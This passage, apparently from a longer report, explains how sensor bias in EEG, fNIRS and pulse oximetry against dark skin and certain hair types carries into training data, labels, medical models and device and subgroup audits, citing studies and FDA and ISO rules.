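Some of the low readings may be correct. *Structural inequities contribute to racial/ethnic differences in neurophysiological tone* studied people who had been through trauma. Black participants had lower baseline skin conductance than White participants, a gap the paper links partly to unequal living conditions. A filter based on baseline level would have removed more Black participants, even though the two groups did not differ significantly during threat learning, the response that fear researchers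 care about.

### How losses multiply

A group's share of the final dataset depends on how many of its members the lab recruits and how many of those get through:

final share = (recruited share × inclusion probability) / (sum of the same product over all groups)

The inclusion probability is the product of the pass rates at each stage. In the invented example below, a lab recruits 1,000 people for an EEG study, and 130 of them belong to a group whose hair makes recording harder.

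| Stage | Affected group: pass rate | Affected group: people left | Everyone else: pass rate | Everyone else: people left | Affected group's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited | – | 130 | – | 870 | 13.0% |
| Cap fits and recording starts | 70% | 91 | 98% | 853 | 9.6% |
| Enough good channels | 85% | 77 | 97% | 827 | 8.6% |
| Enough clean segments | 80% | 62 | 95% | 786 | 7.3% |

The affected group's share falls from 13% to 7.3% because its inclusion probability is 48%, about half of the 90% for everyone else. The drop depends only on this ratio, so a filter that removed half of each group would shrink the dataset but leave the share at 13%.

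The lab may not notice anything odd, because losing 152 of 1,000 people, or 15%, is fairly ordinary. In the studies of children that Morales and colleagues reviewed, the median sample was 66, in many cases counted before exclusions, and the median number analysed was 51. Most of the people this lab excludes, 84 of the 152, aren't in the affected group, so someone reading the list of exclusions would see a mixture of people.

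Real losses can be smaller or larger than those in the invented example. With Kredlow's rejection rates for skin conductance, a group that made up 13% of recruits would still make up 11.7% of the final sample. The fNIRS study that recruited through Craigslist had a larger gap than the example.

The shrunken group then has to supply people for the test set. If the lab holds out a random 20% of participants, the test set has about 12 people from the affected group and 157 others. Suppose the model makes one prediction per person and gets 75% right in both groups. The usual 95% margin of error is

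margin = 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / n)

where n is the number of people. The margin is about 7 points for the 157 and 25 points for the 12. The model's true accuracy for the affected group could therefore be anywhere from 50%, which is guessing on a yes-or-no task, to 100%. (The formula is rough for so few people. An exact method gives 43% to 95%.) Longer recordings from the same 12 people wouldn't help much, because each person's data tend to resemble the rest of that person's data.

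The margin is so wide partly because of cleaning and partly because the affected group made up only 13% of recruits. If the lab had lost nobody, the test set would have included 26 people from the group and the margin would still have been 17 points, so the group would have been hard to assess in a study of this size.

### The people who remain

The people who pass a filter may also be unrepresentative of their own group. Suppose half of the 130 people have cropped or flat hair and an 80% chance of reaching the final dataset, while the other half wear fuller styles and have a 15% chance. About 52 people from the first half and 10 from the second would remain. If the finished model is right 85% of the time for the first half and 55% for the second, its accuracy would be 70% for all 130 people but about 80% for the 62 who remain.

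Filters can unintentionally select for traits such as age. *Computational modeling of threat learning reveals links with anxiety and neuroanatomy* describes a study that excluded 136 participants because of their skin conductance data. Reasons for exclusion included missing more than half of the trials and having an unusual average response. The excluded participants were similar to the others in anxiety and IQ but were older on average. The Craigslist study's filter instead favoured older people.

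Filtering out noisy data can even remove the patients a study is about. Fakorede's paper cites a multi-centre EEG trial in which participants without attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) lost 24% to 30% of their data to noise, and those with ADHD lost more. If restless patients lose the most data, a model trained to recognise ADHD may learn mainly from people who can sit still.

Researchers can partly correct for uneven losses by reweighting the remaining people, usually by one divided by each person's inclusion probability. In the example, each member of the affected group would count as 2.1 people and everyone else as 1.1, which brings the group's share back to 13%. But the lab still has only 62 people from that group. If most of them have flat hair, a single weight for the whole group just makes people with flat hair count more.

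Weighting each hairstyle separately would handle this better. Each person with flat hair would count as 1.25 people and each person with a fuller style as about 6.7, and the estimated accuracy would return to 70%. However, ten people would then represent 65, so one odd recording could noticeably change the result. A 20% test set would probably contain only two of the ten.

Reweighting fails when a group's inclusion probability is zero. If a lab turns away everyone with an afro, their weight would be one divided by zero, and the lab has no recordings to apply it to. The WildPPG dataset has the same problem for skin types 4 to 6. A model trained on such data will still produce predictions for the missing people, but those predictions rest on the assumption that the missing people resemble those who were recorded.

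A lab also can't calculate the weights without knowing the inclusion probabilities, and very few studies appear to collect the hair data needed to work them out.

### What papers leave out

Kwasa and colleagues checked what fNIRS papers report about their participants. They read 90 articles from biomedical optics journals, to represent the engineers who design the equipment, and 87 from neuroscience journals, to represent the people who use it.

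| Characteristic | Optics articles that reported it | Neuroscience articles that reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 84% | 91% |
| Race or ethnicity | 1% | 2% |
| Skin pigmentation | 3% | 0% |
| Hair type | 7% | 3% |

Kwasa's team thinks labs often report gender because of decades of pressure from the US National Institutes of Health, which suggests that labs will report such details when funders insist.

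When articles did mention exclusions, most gave vague reasons such as "poor cap fit" or "noisy data across channels". Either phrase could describe a problem caused by a faulty cable or by an afro. Only four articles gave hair as the main reason, and none cited skin tone. With so little information, Kwasa's team couldn't compare exclusion rates between hair types or skin tones.

The team nonetheless concludes that there is "unequivocally" exclusion based on how curly and dark people's hair is. The four articles show that fNIRS researchers exclude people because of their hair, but not how often. The passages quoted from them describe thick, dense or dark hair, and none mentions curl. Showing that curl matters for fNIRS requires other evidence, such as what happens when technicians try to fit the caps.

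Reporting is better in some neighbouring fields. In the review of 1,489 articles that Oregon State University publicised, Bradford and colleagues found that only 182 of the 1,315 articles (13.8%) in *Psychophysiology*, the main journal for this kind of research, gave participants' race or ethnicity. The figure rose from 8.0% in 1997–2000 to 17.7% in 2017–2020. The overall figures for the two clinical psychology journals in the review were 50.4% and 74.5%. No article in any of the three journals described skin colour or hair texture, so readers could at best check whether losses differed by race.

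More recent figures aren't much better. Morales's team found that 28% of the 700 articles it reviewed on EEG in children reported race, with no clear improvement between 2011 and 2023. Some countries discourage or restrict collecting data on race, which explains part of the gap, but only 51% of the American studies reported it. Researchers in those countries might find it easier to ask about hair type, which is also more relevant to whether an electrode works.

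A paper can report race and still hide the loss if it describes the participants before cleaning. In the invented study, a paper that described all 1,000 recruits would give the affected group's share as 13%, but the group would make up 7.3% of the cleaned data used to train a model. Reviews can have this problem too. Morales's team counted everyone whose EEG researchers collected, so its figure of 8.66% for Black participants may be higher than their share of the data researchers analysed.

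For EEG, cleaning may still matter less than recruitment. Bradford's paper includes early results from a survey of more than 200 EEG researchers. About half had recorded fewer than five Black participants in total. About 71% said they had excluded fewer than five people with curly, tightly coiled, dense or voluminous hair, and about 3% had excluded more than 50. Bradford's team takes this as a sign that most labs lose Black participants mainly by not recruiting them, which fits with the adverts Cruse's team found in Birmingham. But the survey results don't include how many people with these hair types each researcher tested. A researcher who had tested four people with coiled hair and discarded the data from three would also have answered "fewer than five".

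## What trained models inherit

Sensor faults can affect a model by excluding some people from its training data, or by making one of its inputs or its labels wrong for some patients. A model may still work well on people who weren't in its training data, and an error in one input may hardly matter if the model has twenty others. A wrong label can be more serious because it teaches the model to repeat the error. Nearly all the evidence comes from stored hospital and sleep records, and researchers know much less about the models that hospitals use on patients.

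### When a group is missing from the training data

Training adjusts a model until its average error on the training set is as small as possible. With two groups of people, that average is

average error = share_A × error_A + share_B × error_B

If group B's share of the training data is zero, errors on B don't affect the training loss, so nothing in training pushes the model to work well for B. The model may still work well for B if the patterns it learned from group A also hold for B.

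A hypothetical model uses the size of an EEG response to tell whether a person noticed a sound. In people with hair that lies flat, the response averages 12 microvolts when they noticed and 8 when they didn't, with a standard deviation of 2. The best cut-off is 10, and the model is right 84% of the time. If thick hair makes the recorded responses 10% smaller but leaves the noise unchanged, the averages fall to 10.8 and 7.2. With the cut-off still at 10, the model is right only 79% of the time, and it misses 34% of the noticed sounds instead of 16%.

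A cut-off of 9 would raise accuracy for people with thick hair to 82%. A little over half of the loss therefore comes from their absence from the training data. The rest comes from the weaker signal, and recruiting more people with thick hair wouldn't fix it.

Adding a few people with thick hair to the training set wouldn't change the cut-off much either. If they made up 7% of the set, the best single cut-off would move only to about 9.9. The model needs some way to adapt to each person. Software that rescales every recording to its own average size would undo the 10% shrinkage, even if nobody in the training set had thick hair. A model that relied on the timing of the response might not need the correction.

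The EEG studies that compared Black and White participants mostly found similar signal quality, which suggests that a model trained mainly on White participants could work for many Black participants. But those studies didn't compare the accuracy of trained models. The fNIRS study that recruited through Craigslist did test a model, and training on the poor-quality sessions made it worse on the good ones, so more recordings of the same poor quality probably wouldn't have helped.

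Some developers now train large EEG foundation models on recordings pooled from many labs, then adapt them to particular tasks. Pooling fills gaps in the data only if the labs excluded different groups of people. If most labs turned away volunteers with afros, the pooled data will have the same gap. To test whether this affects a model, researchers would record people with a full range of hairstyles, note their hair type, and compare the model's accuracy between hair groups at similar signal quality. Matching on signal quality would separate errors caused by noise from errors caused by recordings unlike the training data.

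### When an input is wrong for some patients

An error that is the same for everyone usually doesn't harm a model's predictions. If every oximeter read 2 points too high, a model trained on those readings would learn cut-offs that were 2 points higher. An error that differs between patients is a problem when the model's inputs don't show which patients have it. A patient with a true saturation of 90% and one with 88.5% may both have a reading of 90%. If their other inputs match, the model gives them the same risk score.

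*Evaluating the Impact of Pulse Oximetry Bias in Machine Learning* (Martins, Matos and colleagues, 2024) compares pairs of models trained on the same patients with the same settings. One model in each pair received the oximeter reading, SpO2, and the other received SaO2 from an arterial blood sample. Any difference in performance therefore had to come from how staff measured oxygen.

Both measurements came from *BOLD, a blood-gas and oximetry linked dataset* (Matos, Struja and colleagues, 2023). BOLD combines records from three databases of American intensive care patients and links oximeter readings to blood samples taken within five minutes. The original release included only the first such pair from each hospital stay. Martins's team added the later ones, for a total of 163,396 pairs from 34,252 patients.

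The models' inputs also included the patient's age, sex, existing illnesses, other vital signs, blood test results and organ failure scores. Race was not an input, so the models couldn't learn a separate oxygen cut-off for each racial group. The team split the patients into ten parts, then trained on nine and tested on the tenth, using each part as the test set once.

Each model predicted one of three outcomes:

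- whether the patient would die in hospital
- whether the patient's respiratory SOFA score would be at least 1 in the next 24 hours
- whether the overall SOFA score would rise by at least 2

SOFA, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, rates six organ systems from 0 (normal) to 4 (severe failure).

The most important measure here is recall, the share of bad outcomes that the model predicts. Among patients whose oximeter read at least 3 points too high, recall for death was 63% with SaO2 and 59% with SpO2, the oximeter reading, so the model using SpO2 missed about four more of every 100 deaths. Recall also fell on the two SOFA tasks when the oximeter read too high, and the difference grew with the size of the error.

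When the oximeter read too low, patients looked sicker than they were, so the SpO2 model detected more of the bad outcomes but also raised more false alarms.

For patients whose oximeter read too high, the SpO2 model had better overall accuracy than the SaO2 model, even though it missed more deaths. Most predictions concerned patients who would survive, so a model that raised fewer alarms was right more often. Anyone choosing between the two models on accuracy in these patients would have picked the SpO2 model.

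### How much the oximeter changed

The fall from 63% to 59% was among patients selected because their oximeter was badly wrong. The effect on whole groups is smaller. *A Data-Driven Framework for the Assessment and Mitigation of Clinical Measurement Disparities* (Martins, 2024), a master's thesis on the same experiments, gives recall by race. The table shows results from XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. Each cell lists recall with SaO2 first, then recall with SpO2.

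| Outcome | All patients | Black | Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 58.1% → 57.7% | 54.9% → 53.3% | 63.5% → 58.8% | 57.7% → 57.8% |
| Respiratory SOFA of 1 or more | 66.4% → 66.2% | 67.2% → 65.2% | 68.3% → 65.9% | 66.0% → 66.0% |
| SOFA rise of 2 or more | 64.4% → 64.1% | 66.4% → 65.3% | 62.4% → 57.7% | 64.2% → 64.2% |

Across all patients, the oximeter made almost no difference, partly because readings that were too low offset those that were too high. There was also almost no change for White patients, who made up 76% of the dataset. But recall for Black patients fell by 1.1 to 2.0 points on all three tasks.

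One would expect this pattern from an oximeter that reads higher on dark skin, but the evidence is weak. Only two changes in the table were statistically significant: the fall for Black patients on the respiratory score and the fall for Asian patients on the overall SOFA score. However, the published paper describes the differences for Black patients as not significant. The team compared many groups, tasks and measures, so a few significant results could be due to chance. The ten rounds of testing also shared most of their training data, which tends to make such results look more certain than they are.

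Asian patients had the largest falls. Pigment alone can't easily explain this, as with the gap between Asian and White patients in EquiOx. But BOLD included only 605 Asian patients, so the size of these falls is very uncertain.

The oximeter also doesn't explain the whole racial gap in predicting deaths. The model's recall was 4.5 points lower for Black patients than for White patients with SpO2, and still 2.8 points lower with SaO2. Replacing every oximeter reading with a blood measurement would therefore have removed less than half of the gap. On the other two tasks, the SaO2 model had higher recall for Black patients than for White patients.

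The drop in recall also depended on the model. With logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs, switching from SaO2 to SpO2 lowered recall for Black patients by only 0.4 to 0.7 points.

The models may have lost so little because they had other information about oxygen, including the patient's past respiratory SOFA score, which doctors normally calculate from the oxygen pressure in an arterial blood sample. A model for a general ward or for home monitoring would often have no such score, so an oximeter error could affect it more. The experiment also included only patients whose doctors had ordered an arterial sample, and sicker patients tend to have more samples. The roughly 18% of patients who died in hospital supplied 24% of the pairs, so the recall figures give more weight to patients with many blood tests.

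### When the label is wrong for some patients

In sleep apnea, an oximeter can affect the outcome that a model learns to predict. People with the condition repeatedly stop breathing or breathe too shallowly during sleep. Airflow sensors can detect these episodes, but a common scoring rule counts an episode only if SpO2 also falls by at least 4 points. The number of counted episodes per hour determines the severity rating.

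Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports how Ali Azarbarzin and colleagues at Mass General Brigham checked this rule in two large American cohorts, the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA) and the Sleep Heart Health Study (SHHS). The share of airflow episodes that met the 4-point rule was 21% lower in Black than in White participants in MESA, and 20% lower in SHHS. The team found no comparable racial difference when it scored episodes by the heart's response instead.

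A 20% undercount could change a diagnosis. Doctors usually call apnea moderate starting at 15 episodes an hour. If the rule should count 18 episodes an hour for a patient but misses 20% of them, it would count 14.4, and the diagnosis would be mild apnea.

An oximeter that reads too high can cause an episode to go uncounted only if its error grows as saturation falls. When a patient's true saturation falls from 96% to 92%, a device that reads 0.5 points too high at 96% and 1.5 points too high at 92% shows a fall of only 3 points, so the episode doesn't count. If the device always read 1 point too high, it would show a fall from 97% to 93%, which still counts. Gudelunas's team found that the error grew as saturation fell in healthy volunteers with medium and dark skin.

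Azarbarzin's team compared oximeter readings with airflow and heart rate rather than with arterial blood measurements, and grouped people by race rather than skin tone. Some of the smaller falls in oxygen readings could be real, because a shorter pause in breathing or more oxygen left in the lungs also produces a smaller fall. The heart-rate result makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

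In both cohorts, Black participants whose heart-rate scores indicated more severe apnea had more cardiovascular events or deaths, while the oxygen-based scores had no significant association with these outcomes. If the oxygen-based labels partly reflect how the oximeter works on dark skin, they should predict disease less well. But the cohorts had fewer Black participants than White ones, so a real association could also have failed to reach significance.

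A model trained to detect apnea using labels from the 4-point rule would learn from these undercounts, and its test labels would contain them too.

### A model that learned oxygen from breathing

Developers already train models on these cohorts. *Contactless Oxygen Monitoring with Gated Transformer* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that estimates blood oxygen from breathing alone. It was meant to monitor people at home without a finger clip, by bouncing weak radio signals off the body to track chest movement. The researchers had radio recordings from only 32 people, so they trained the model on breathing-belt signals from three sleep studies, SHHS, MESA and MrOS (a study of older men). Those studies supplied about 48,000 hours of data from 5,765 people, and the label for every second was an oximeter reading.

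In the combined data, the oximeter gave Black participants a higher average saturation than White participants. The model's predictions for the two groups were closer together, and He and colleagues conclude that the model corrected or reduced the oximeter's bias.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the oximeter reads b points higher on dark skin:

oximeter reading = true saturation + b × D + noise

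where D is 1 for a person with dark skin and 0 for anyone else. A model that minimises its squared error will predict

prediction = expected true saturation + b × p

where p is the probability, given the model's inputs, that the person has dark skin. (He's team trained on a somewhat different measure of error, but the reasoning is similar.) If breathing reveals nothing about skin tone and 10% of participants have dark skin, p is 0.1 for everyone. With b at 1.5, every prediction is 0.15 points too high, and the gap between the groups disappears. If the inputs did reveal skin tone, p would be close to 1 for some people and 0 for others, and the model would reproduce nearly the whole 1.5-point gap.

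A model's inputs help determine how much label bias it inherits. A model that predicts low oxygen from EEG might be riskier for someone with coiled hair and dark skin than one that uses breathing. If people with thick hair also tend to have dark skin, the model could learn to associate the extra noise in their EEG with a "normal" oxygen label.

The smaller gap doesn't prove that the breathing model is accurate. If the true average saturations of Black and White participants differed, a model that couldn't distinguish the groups might shrink that difference too. Only arterial samples could show which gap was correct, and He's team had just oximeter readings.

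The model's average error on the sleep data was 1.58 points against the oximeter, about as large as the bias it might be removing. Its errors were larger when oxygen was very low. The team attributes this to the labels, because people spend much less of the night with low oxygen than with normal oxygen. Removing the average racial gap would be of limited use if the model missed dangerous drops in oxygen.

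### When the label is a clinician's decision

Many medical labels record what staff did rather than the patient's condition. A developer who wants to predict who needs oxygen may use records of who received it, because hospitals already have them. If oximeter readings or prejudice influenced who received oxygen, the labels reflect that influence even when SpO2 isn't among the model's inputs.

Stanford Health Policy's *How a Biased Medical Device Is Widening the Racial Health Gap* describes a study in which Marcella Alsan and colleagues analysed 3.5 million emergency visits to 105 facilities in the US veterans' health system between 2014 and 2018. Black patients received significantly less follow-up care, including supplemental oxygen, than White patients with the same oximeter reading. The study included patients with and without an arterial sample, which avoided the selection problem in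 studies of paired readings.

The oximeter can't fully explain why Black patients received oxygen less often. If staff relied only on the reading, they would have treated patients with equal readings equally. If they also noticed how ill each patient looked, they should have given Black patients oxygen more often, because their true saturation is likely to be lower at the same reading. Something else must have contributed, such as unequal treatment or differences in why people came to the emergency department. Whatever the cause, a model trained to predict who gets oxygen could learn the lower rate if its inputs revealed race.

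In *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate any effect of oxygen measurements on how often Black patients went on a ventilator with a breathing tube, and for how long. Directly comparing Black and White patients would not isolate this effect, because the groups also differ in age, existing illnesses and blood test results, all of which affect the decision to ventilate.

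The team therefore compared two hypothetical averages for the same patients:

effect = E[Y if Black] − E[Y if Black, with oxygen measurements as if White]

Y is the outcome, such as hours on a ventilator, and E means its average. Only the oxygen measurements change between the two terms. Other test results and vital signs stay as they would be for a Black patient. Nobody can observe the second average, so the team estimated it with statistical models fitted to records from two databases.

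| Database | Admissions | Effect on the share ventilated | Effect on time ventilated |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, many US hospitals | 37,222 | −0.21 percentage points | +2.3 hours |
| MIMIC-IV, one Boston hospital | 4,897 | −0.46 percentage points | +7.4 hours |

The effect on ventilator use was tiny, at two to five fewer patients per 1,000 admissions, and its direction is consistent with a device that hides low oxygen. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clinicians may use enough other information to make up for a misleading reading. They also found that ignoring the other test results could exaggerate the effect or even reverse it, which is a reason to be cautious about simpler studies.

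The effect on ventilation time was larger but harder to explain. In both databases, Black patients spent longer on ventilators when the oximeter showed 90% to 95% and was 10 to 20 points too high. Missing a fall in oxygen could delay treatment and leave a patient sicker, but the study didn't test this. A missed fall also can't explain why Black patients in both databases spent longer on ventilators when the oximeter showed 80% to 90% and was 10 to 20 points too low. Zhang's team notes that the Boston result is broadly in line with reported racial differences in end-of-life care.

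The effect also includes any real difference in oxygen levels, as well as device error, because the "oxygen measurements" in the formula are true SaO2, SpO2 and the difference between them. The method assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both the oxygen measurements and the other test results. Shock could easily affect both, because it weakens the pulse in the finger and worsens blood tests. The 95% confidence interval for the Boston result, 6.9 to 7.9 hours, doesn't account for the possibility that this assumption is wrong.

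If the estimates are roughly right, how much a model inherits through this route depends on its label. A model that predicts whether a patient will go on a ventilator would inherit very little, while one that predicts how long the patient will stay on it could inherit more. However, Zhang's team studied clinicians' decisions and didn't train a model to make them.

### Stored records and systems in use

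None of these studies followed a model used to treat patients. Martins's team built its models for an experiment on old records, and He's team called its results an initial proof of concept that needed clinical studies. Alsan's and Zhang's teams studied real care, but people made the decisions. The hospital evidence also overlaps, because Martins's and Zhang's teams both used records from eICU and MIMIC-IV.

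According to one clinician's commentary in ICCN, the newsletter for intensive care staff, nobody has measured how oximeter bias affects a deployed intensive care model. The clinician did not search the literature systematically and may have missed studies. The commentary identifies sepsis alerts, self-adjusting ventilators and models that predict deterioration as places to look, since all of them can use SpO2.

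The harm from a deployed system could be smaller or larger than the experiments suggest. A nurse who sees a patient struggling to breathe can ignore a low risk score. A ventilator that sets the oxygen supply directly from SpO2 gives staff less chance to intervene, because it can adjust the supply before anyone questions the reading.

To measure the harm, a hospital would have to record the model's scores, what staff did in response, the type of oximeter and the patient's skin tone. It would also need to take arterial blood samples on a fixed schedule. If staff drew blood only when they were worried, the study would miss patients who were in danger but looked safe according to both the oximeter and the model.

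## What device tests and model audits miss

Manufacturers test an oximeter on volunteers before they sell it for medical use, and developers can test a trained model with a subgroup audit, which compares its performance between groups. Both can miss a large difference between groups. The usual oximeter test combines everyone's errors into one number, so a device can pass even if it reads several points too high on dark skin. An audit of a model that predicts low oxygen can show equal accuracy for every group because the labels came from the same faulty oximeter as the inputs.

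### How FDA clears an oximeter

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears an oximeter for medical use if it is similar enough to devices the agency already allows on the market. The evidence on accuracy comes from a controlled desaturation study, which works much like calibration. Healthy volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen, so their arterial oxygen saturation (SaO2) falls in steps from about 100% to 70%. At each step, researchers pair the oximeter reading with the SaO2 from a blood sample.

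The manufacturer then combines all the errors into the root mean square error (A_RMS). FDA's 2013 guidance set the limit for A_RMS at 3% for most sensors.

Squaring the errors removes their sign, so a reading 3 points too high counts the same as one 3 points too low, though only the first could hide low oxygen. Pooling the volunteers can also hide a difference between groups. If everyone gives the same number of readings, then

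pooled A_RMS = √(share_light × A_light² + share_dark × A_dark²)

Suppose an oximeter has no average error on light skin and reads 3 points too high on dark skin, with a standard deviation of 2 points in both groups. Its A_RMS is 2.0 on light skin and 3.6 on dark skin. With eight light-skinned and two dark-skinned volunteers, the pooled A_RMS is 2.4, and the device passes. Even if dark-skinned volunteers made up half the group, the pooled A_RMS would be 2.9, and the device would still pass. Detecting the problem requires comparing the groups directly.

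### The 2013 rules and their replacements

FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft issued in January 2025, adds that comparison and calls for a much larger study:

| | 2013 guidance | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | 10 or more | 150 or more |
| Paired readings | 200 or more | 3,000 or more |
| Volunteers with dark skin | At least two people or 15%, whichever is more | At least 25% in Monk shades 8–10, half of them with a forehead ITA of −50° or lower |
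| Overall error | A_RMS of 3% or less for most sensors | A_RMS under 3%, including the top of its 95% confidence interval |
| Difference in average error between skin tones | No limit | Under 3.5 points at an SaO2 of 70–85%, and under 1.5 points above 85% |

Under the draft, manufacturers would compare the device's error among volunteers whose foreheads are light, medium or dark on the Monk scale. They would also measure ITA where the sensor's light enters the skin and estimate how much the average error changes over 100°, which spans nearly the whole range of human skin. The draft advises against reusing volunteers from the study that produced the device's calibration curve, much as developers keep test data apart from training data.

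The new limits still allow differences large enough to matter. Scaled to 100° of ITA, the differences between dark and light skin in EXAKT are roughly 0.7 to 1.7 points. Much of that range is below FDA's 1.5-point limit, yet every device missed low oxygen more than twice as often in patients with dark skin. The comparison is rough, because EXAKT's patients were very ill and the team measured skin color on the back of the hand. A device also needs a measured difference well below 1.5 points to pass, because its confidence interval has to stay under the limit.

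FDA's draft itself recommends excluding volunteers with uneven skin tone on the forehead or at the sensor site. This is understandable, because one colour reading can't describe such a person's skin, but the study then can't show how well the device works on them.

The other main set of rules comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose 2017 standard allowed an A_RMS of up to 4%. ISO's update, *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), published in April 2026, lowers the maximum A_RMS and requires more volunteers with a wider range of skin pigmentation. Manufacturers must also calculate the differential bias, which is how much a device's average error for a person depends on a factor such as pigmentation.

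FDA was still working on its guidance in October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that finalising it was a second-tier priority for the 2027 fiscal year, which means FDA will publish it if it has the resources. FDA was taking comments on its priorities until November 30, so a final version by early December is unlikely.

Even the final version will be a recommendation. The draft also leaves out oximeters sold for general wellness, sport or aviation, which make up most of those sold over the counter, according to the science magazine Undark. A researcher who buys a cheap oximeter for a home study may therefore collect training data with a sensor that no regulator has reviewed.

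### What clearance documents contain

Manufacturers don't have to follow FDA guidance, and the public record suggests that many didn't follow the 2013 version. Kadija Ferryman and colleagues at Johns Hopkins searched 767 summaries of oximeter clearances from 1996 to 2024 for any of 17 terms about race, ethnicity or skin colour. Sleep Review, a magazine for sleep clinicians, reports the results:

| Period | Summaries | Summaries with at least one term |
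|---|---|---|
| 1996–2012 | 412 | 17 (4.1%) |
| 2013–2015 | 87 | 12 (13.8%) |
| 2016–2024 | 268 | 67 (25%) |

The rise after 2013 suggests that the guidance had some effect, though other changes over those years could have contributed. But a keyword search is an imprecise measure of testing, because a manufacturer may have tested people with dark skin without mentioning it in the public summary. FDA wrote in a background paper that it has required data on volunteers with different skin pigmentation in its reviews. The search therefore does not show that three-quarters of recent devices had no such test.

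Even when a summary contains one of the terms, the test may have been inadequate. Many summaries described volunteers only as "dark" or "light", or gave only their race or ethnicity. The 2013 guidance left "darkly pigmented" open to interpretation, and judging skin color by eye is unreliable. *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia* reports that, among 34 healthy volunteers, a commonly used visual scale often classed people as darkly pigmented when ITA did not. A manufacturer could have met the 2013 recommendation with two volunteers whose skin was only moderately dark.

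### Thirty-four oximeters, four sets of rules

In *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment*, Hughes and colleagues (2025) tested 34 common oximeters to see how many would pass existing and expected rules. They tested each device on at least 24 healthy adults, at least a quarter of whom had dark skin, and lowered the volunteers' arterial saturation to as low as 70%. They used the criteria that FDA and ISO had shared when the study began, which may differ in detail from the published versions.

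| Rules | Devices that passed, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| ISO 2017 (A_RMS of 4% or less) | 28 |
| FDA 2013 (A_RMS of 3% or less) | 22 |
| Expected ISO rules (A_RMS and differential bias) | 21 |
| Expected FDA rules | 1 |

Only one of the 34 devices passed under the expected FDA rules, but failing doesn't mean a device is biased. Across the full range of saturations, 11 of the 34 read higher on dark skin than on light skin. Many of the failures probably came from small groups of volunteers, because a manufacturer has to show with statistical confidence that the difference is below the limit.

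Suppose a device's measured difference is 0.8 points. With 24 volunteers, the margin of error might be 1.5 points, so the true difference could be as high as 2.3 points and the device would fail the 1.5-point limit. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of volunteers, so with 150 it would be about 0.6 points. The true difference could then be as high as 1.4 points, and the same device would pass. Hughes's team found that more devices passed when the groups were larger than 24.

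The team also simulated different selections of volunteers and found that 18 of the 34 devices could pass or fail depending on who was included. A manufacturer could therefore easily get a favourable result by repeating the test. If half of all possible groups would give a device a pass, three separate studies would have an 88% chance of producing at least one pass. FDA's draft recommends enrolling people consecutively and accounting for everyone enrolled, which makes it harder to pick volunteers within a study.

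Some of the 23 devices that didn't read higher on dark skin may still have the problem. A difference of half a point is hard to detect with 24 people, and EXAKT, which tested far more people who were also much sicker, found a difference in every device. In the study of 11 fingertip oximeters, nine performed worse on the darkest skin than on the lightest.

But some oximeters seem to have very little pigment error. *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults* combined nine studies of one device, with more than 10,000 readings. The only significant difference between dark and light skin was 0.28 points, at saturations of 70% to 80%. Bias evidently varies among oximeters, which is a good reason to test each model.

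### Could the new FDA rules do harm?

Michael Lipnick, Odinakachukwu Ehie and colleagues wrote in *JAMA* that the draft was a significant improvement but could also cause harm. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* reproduces their argument. Few laboratories can run desaturation studies on 150 people, and the studies are expensive, so perhaps only one or two manufacturers could complete them soon. Smaller companies might leave the market. Large ones might test only their new models, which would push hospitals to buy expensive replacements. If prices rose or oximeters became harder to get, some patients could have no oximeter, which would probably be worse for them than having one with a modest error.

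Lipnick's group also worries that buyers will assume a newly cleared device is better than an old one. Hughes's results give some support to this concern, since the same hardware can fail a test with 24 volunteers and pass one with 150.

The group would prefer an adaptive study, in which the number of volunteers depends on how much the device's readings vary. A very consistent oximeter might need far fewer than 150. FDA's draft already mentions adaptive designs, so the disagreement is partly about detail, and the critics mainly want a stated minimum. Their objection to FDA's cut-offs for differences between skin tones seems more serious. They say FDA based these largely on preliminary data from one or two oximeters.

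Other criticisms suggest that the draft is too lenient. Only a quarter of the volunteers need to be in the darkest Monk group, and only half of those need a low ITA, so a study could qualify with 12.5% of its volunteers having objectively dark skin, or 19 people in a study of 150. Manufacturers would also still be allowed to warm volunteers' hands, which improves blood flow and strengthens the pulse the sensor detects. Gudelunas's team found the most missed cases in people with dark skin and low perfusion, a combination that warming removes from the test. FDA would have manufacturers report the range of pulse strength, so a careful reader could at least notice if weak pulses were missing.

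Whether a stricter test would help patients overall depends on how many manufacturers can afford it and how well it predicts performance in hospitals, neither of which is known yet.

### When an audited group is too small

Subgroup audits have problems similar to device tests. Results from the small test sets that remain after data cleaning have wide margins of error, and a comparison between two groups is even less certain than the result for either one. The margin of error also depends on which mistakes the auditor counts, since a measure such as recall is calculated only from people who have the condition.

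To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in recall between groups A and B, an audit needs roughly this many people with the condition from group B:

n = 7.84 × [recall_B × (1 − recall_B) + recall_A × (1 − recall_A) / k] / (recall_A − recall_B)²

where k is the number of people with the condition in group A for each one in group B. Suppose a model detects 80% of cases in group A and 70% in group B, and group B makes up 13% of patients. Then k is 6.7 and n is about 183. If one patient in ten has the condition, the audit needs about 1,830 patients from group B and 14,000 patients altogether. An audit of 1,000 patients would include only about 13 relevant people from group B, and would probably report that it found no significant difference.

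An auditor can avoid this by calculating in advance how many people each group needs and recruiting extra people from the smaller group. FDA recommends that a study give a good enough device at least an 80% chance of meeting each of its criteria. The manufacturer has the burden of proof, so a device fails if its study is too small to rule out a large difference. Many simple audits would instead pass a model unless they found a significant difference, which makes a small sample an advantage for the developer. Model developers could adopt FDA's approach by choosing the largest acceptable difference beforehand and showing that the whole confidence interval is below it. Some good models would then fail for lack of data, as some oximeters probably did in Hughes's study.

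### When the missing people are missing from the test too

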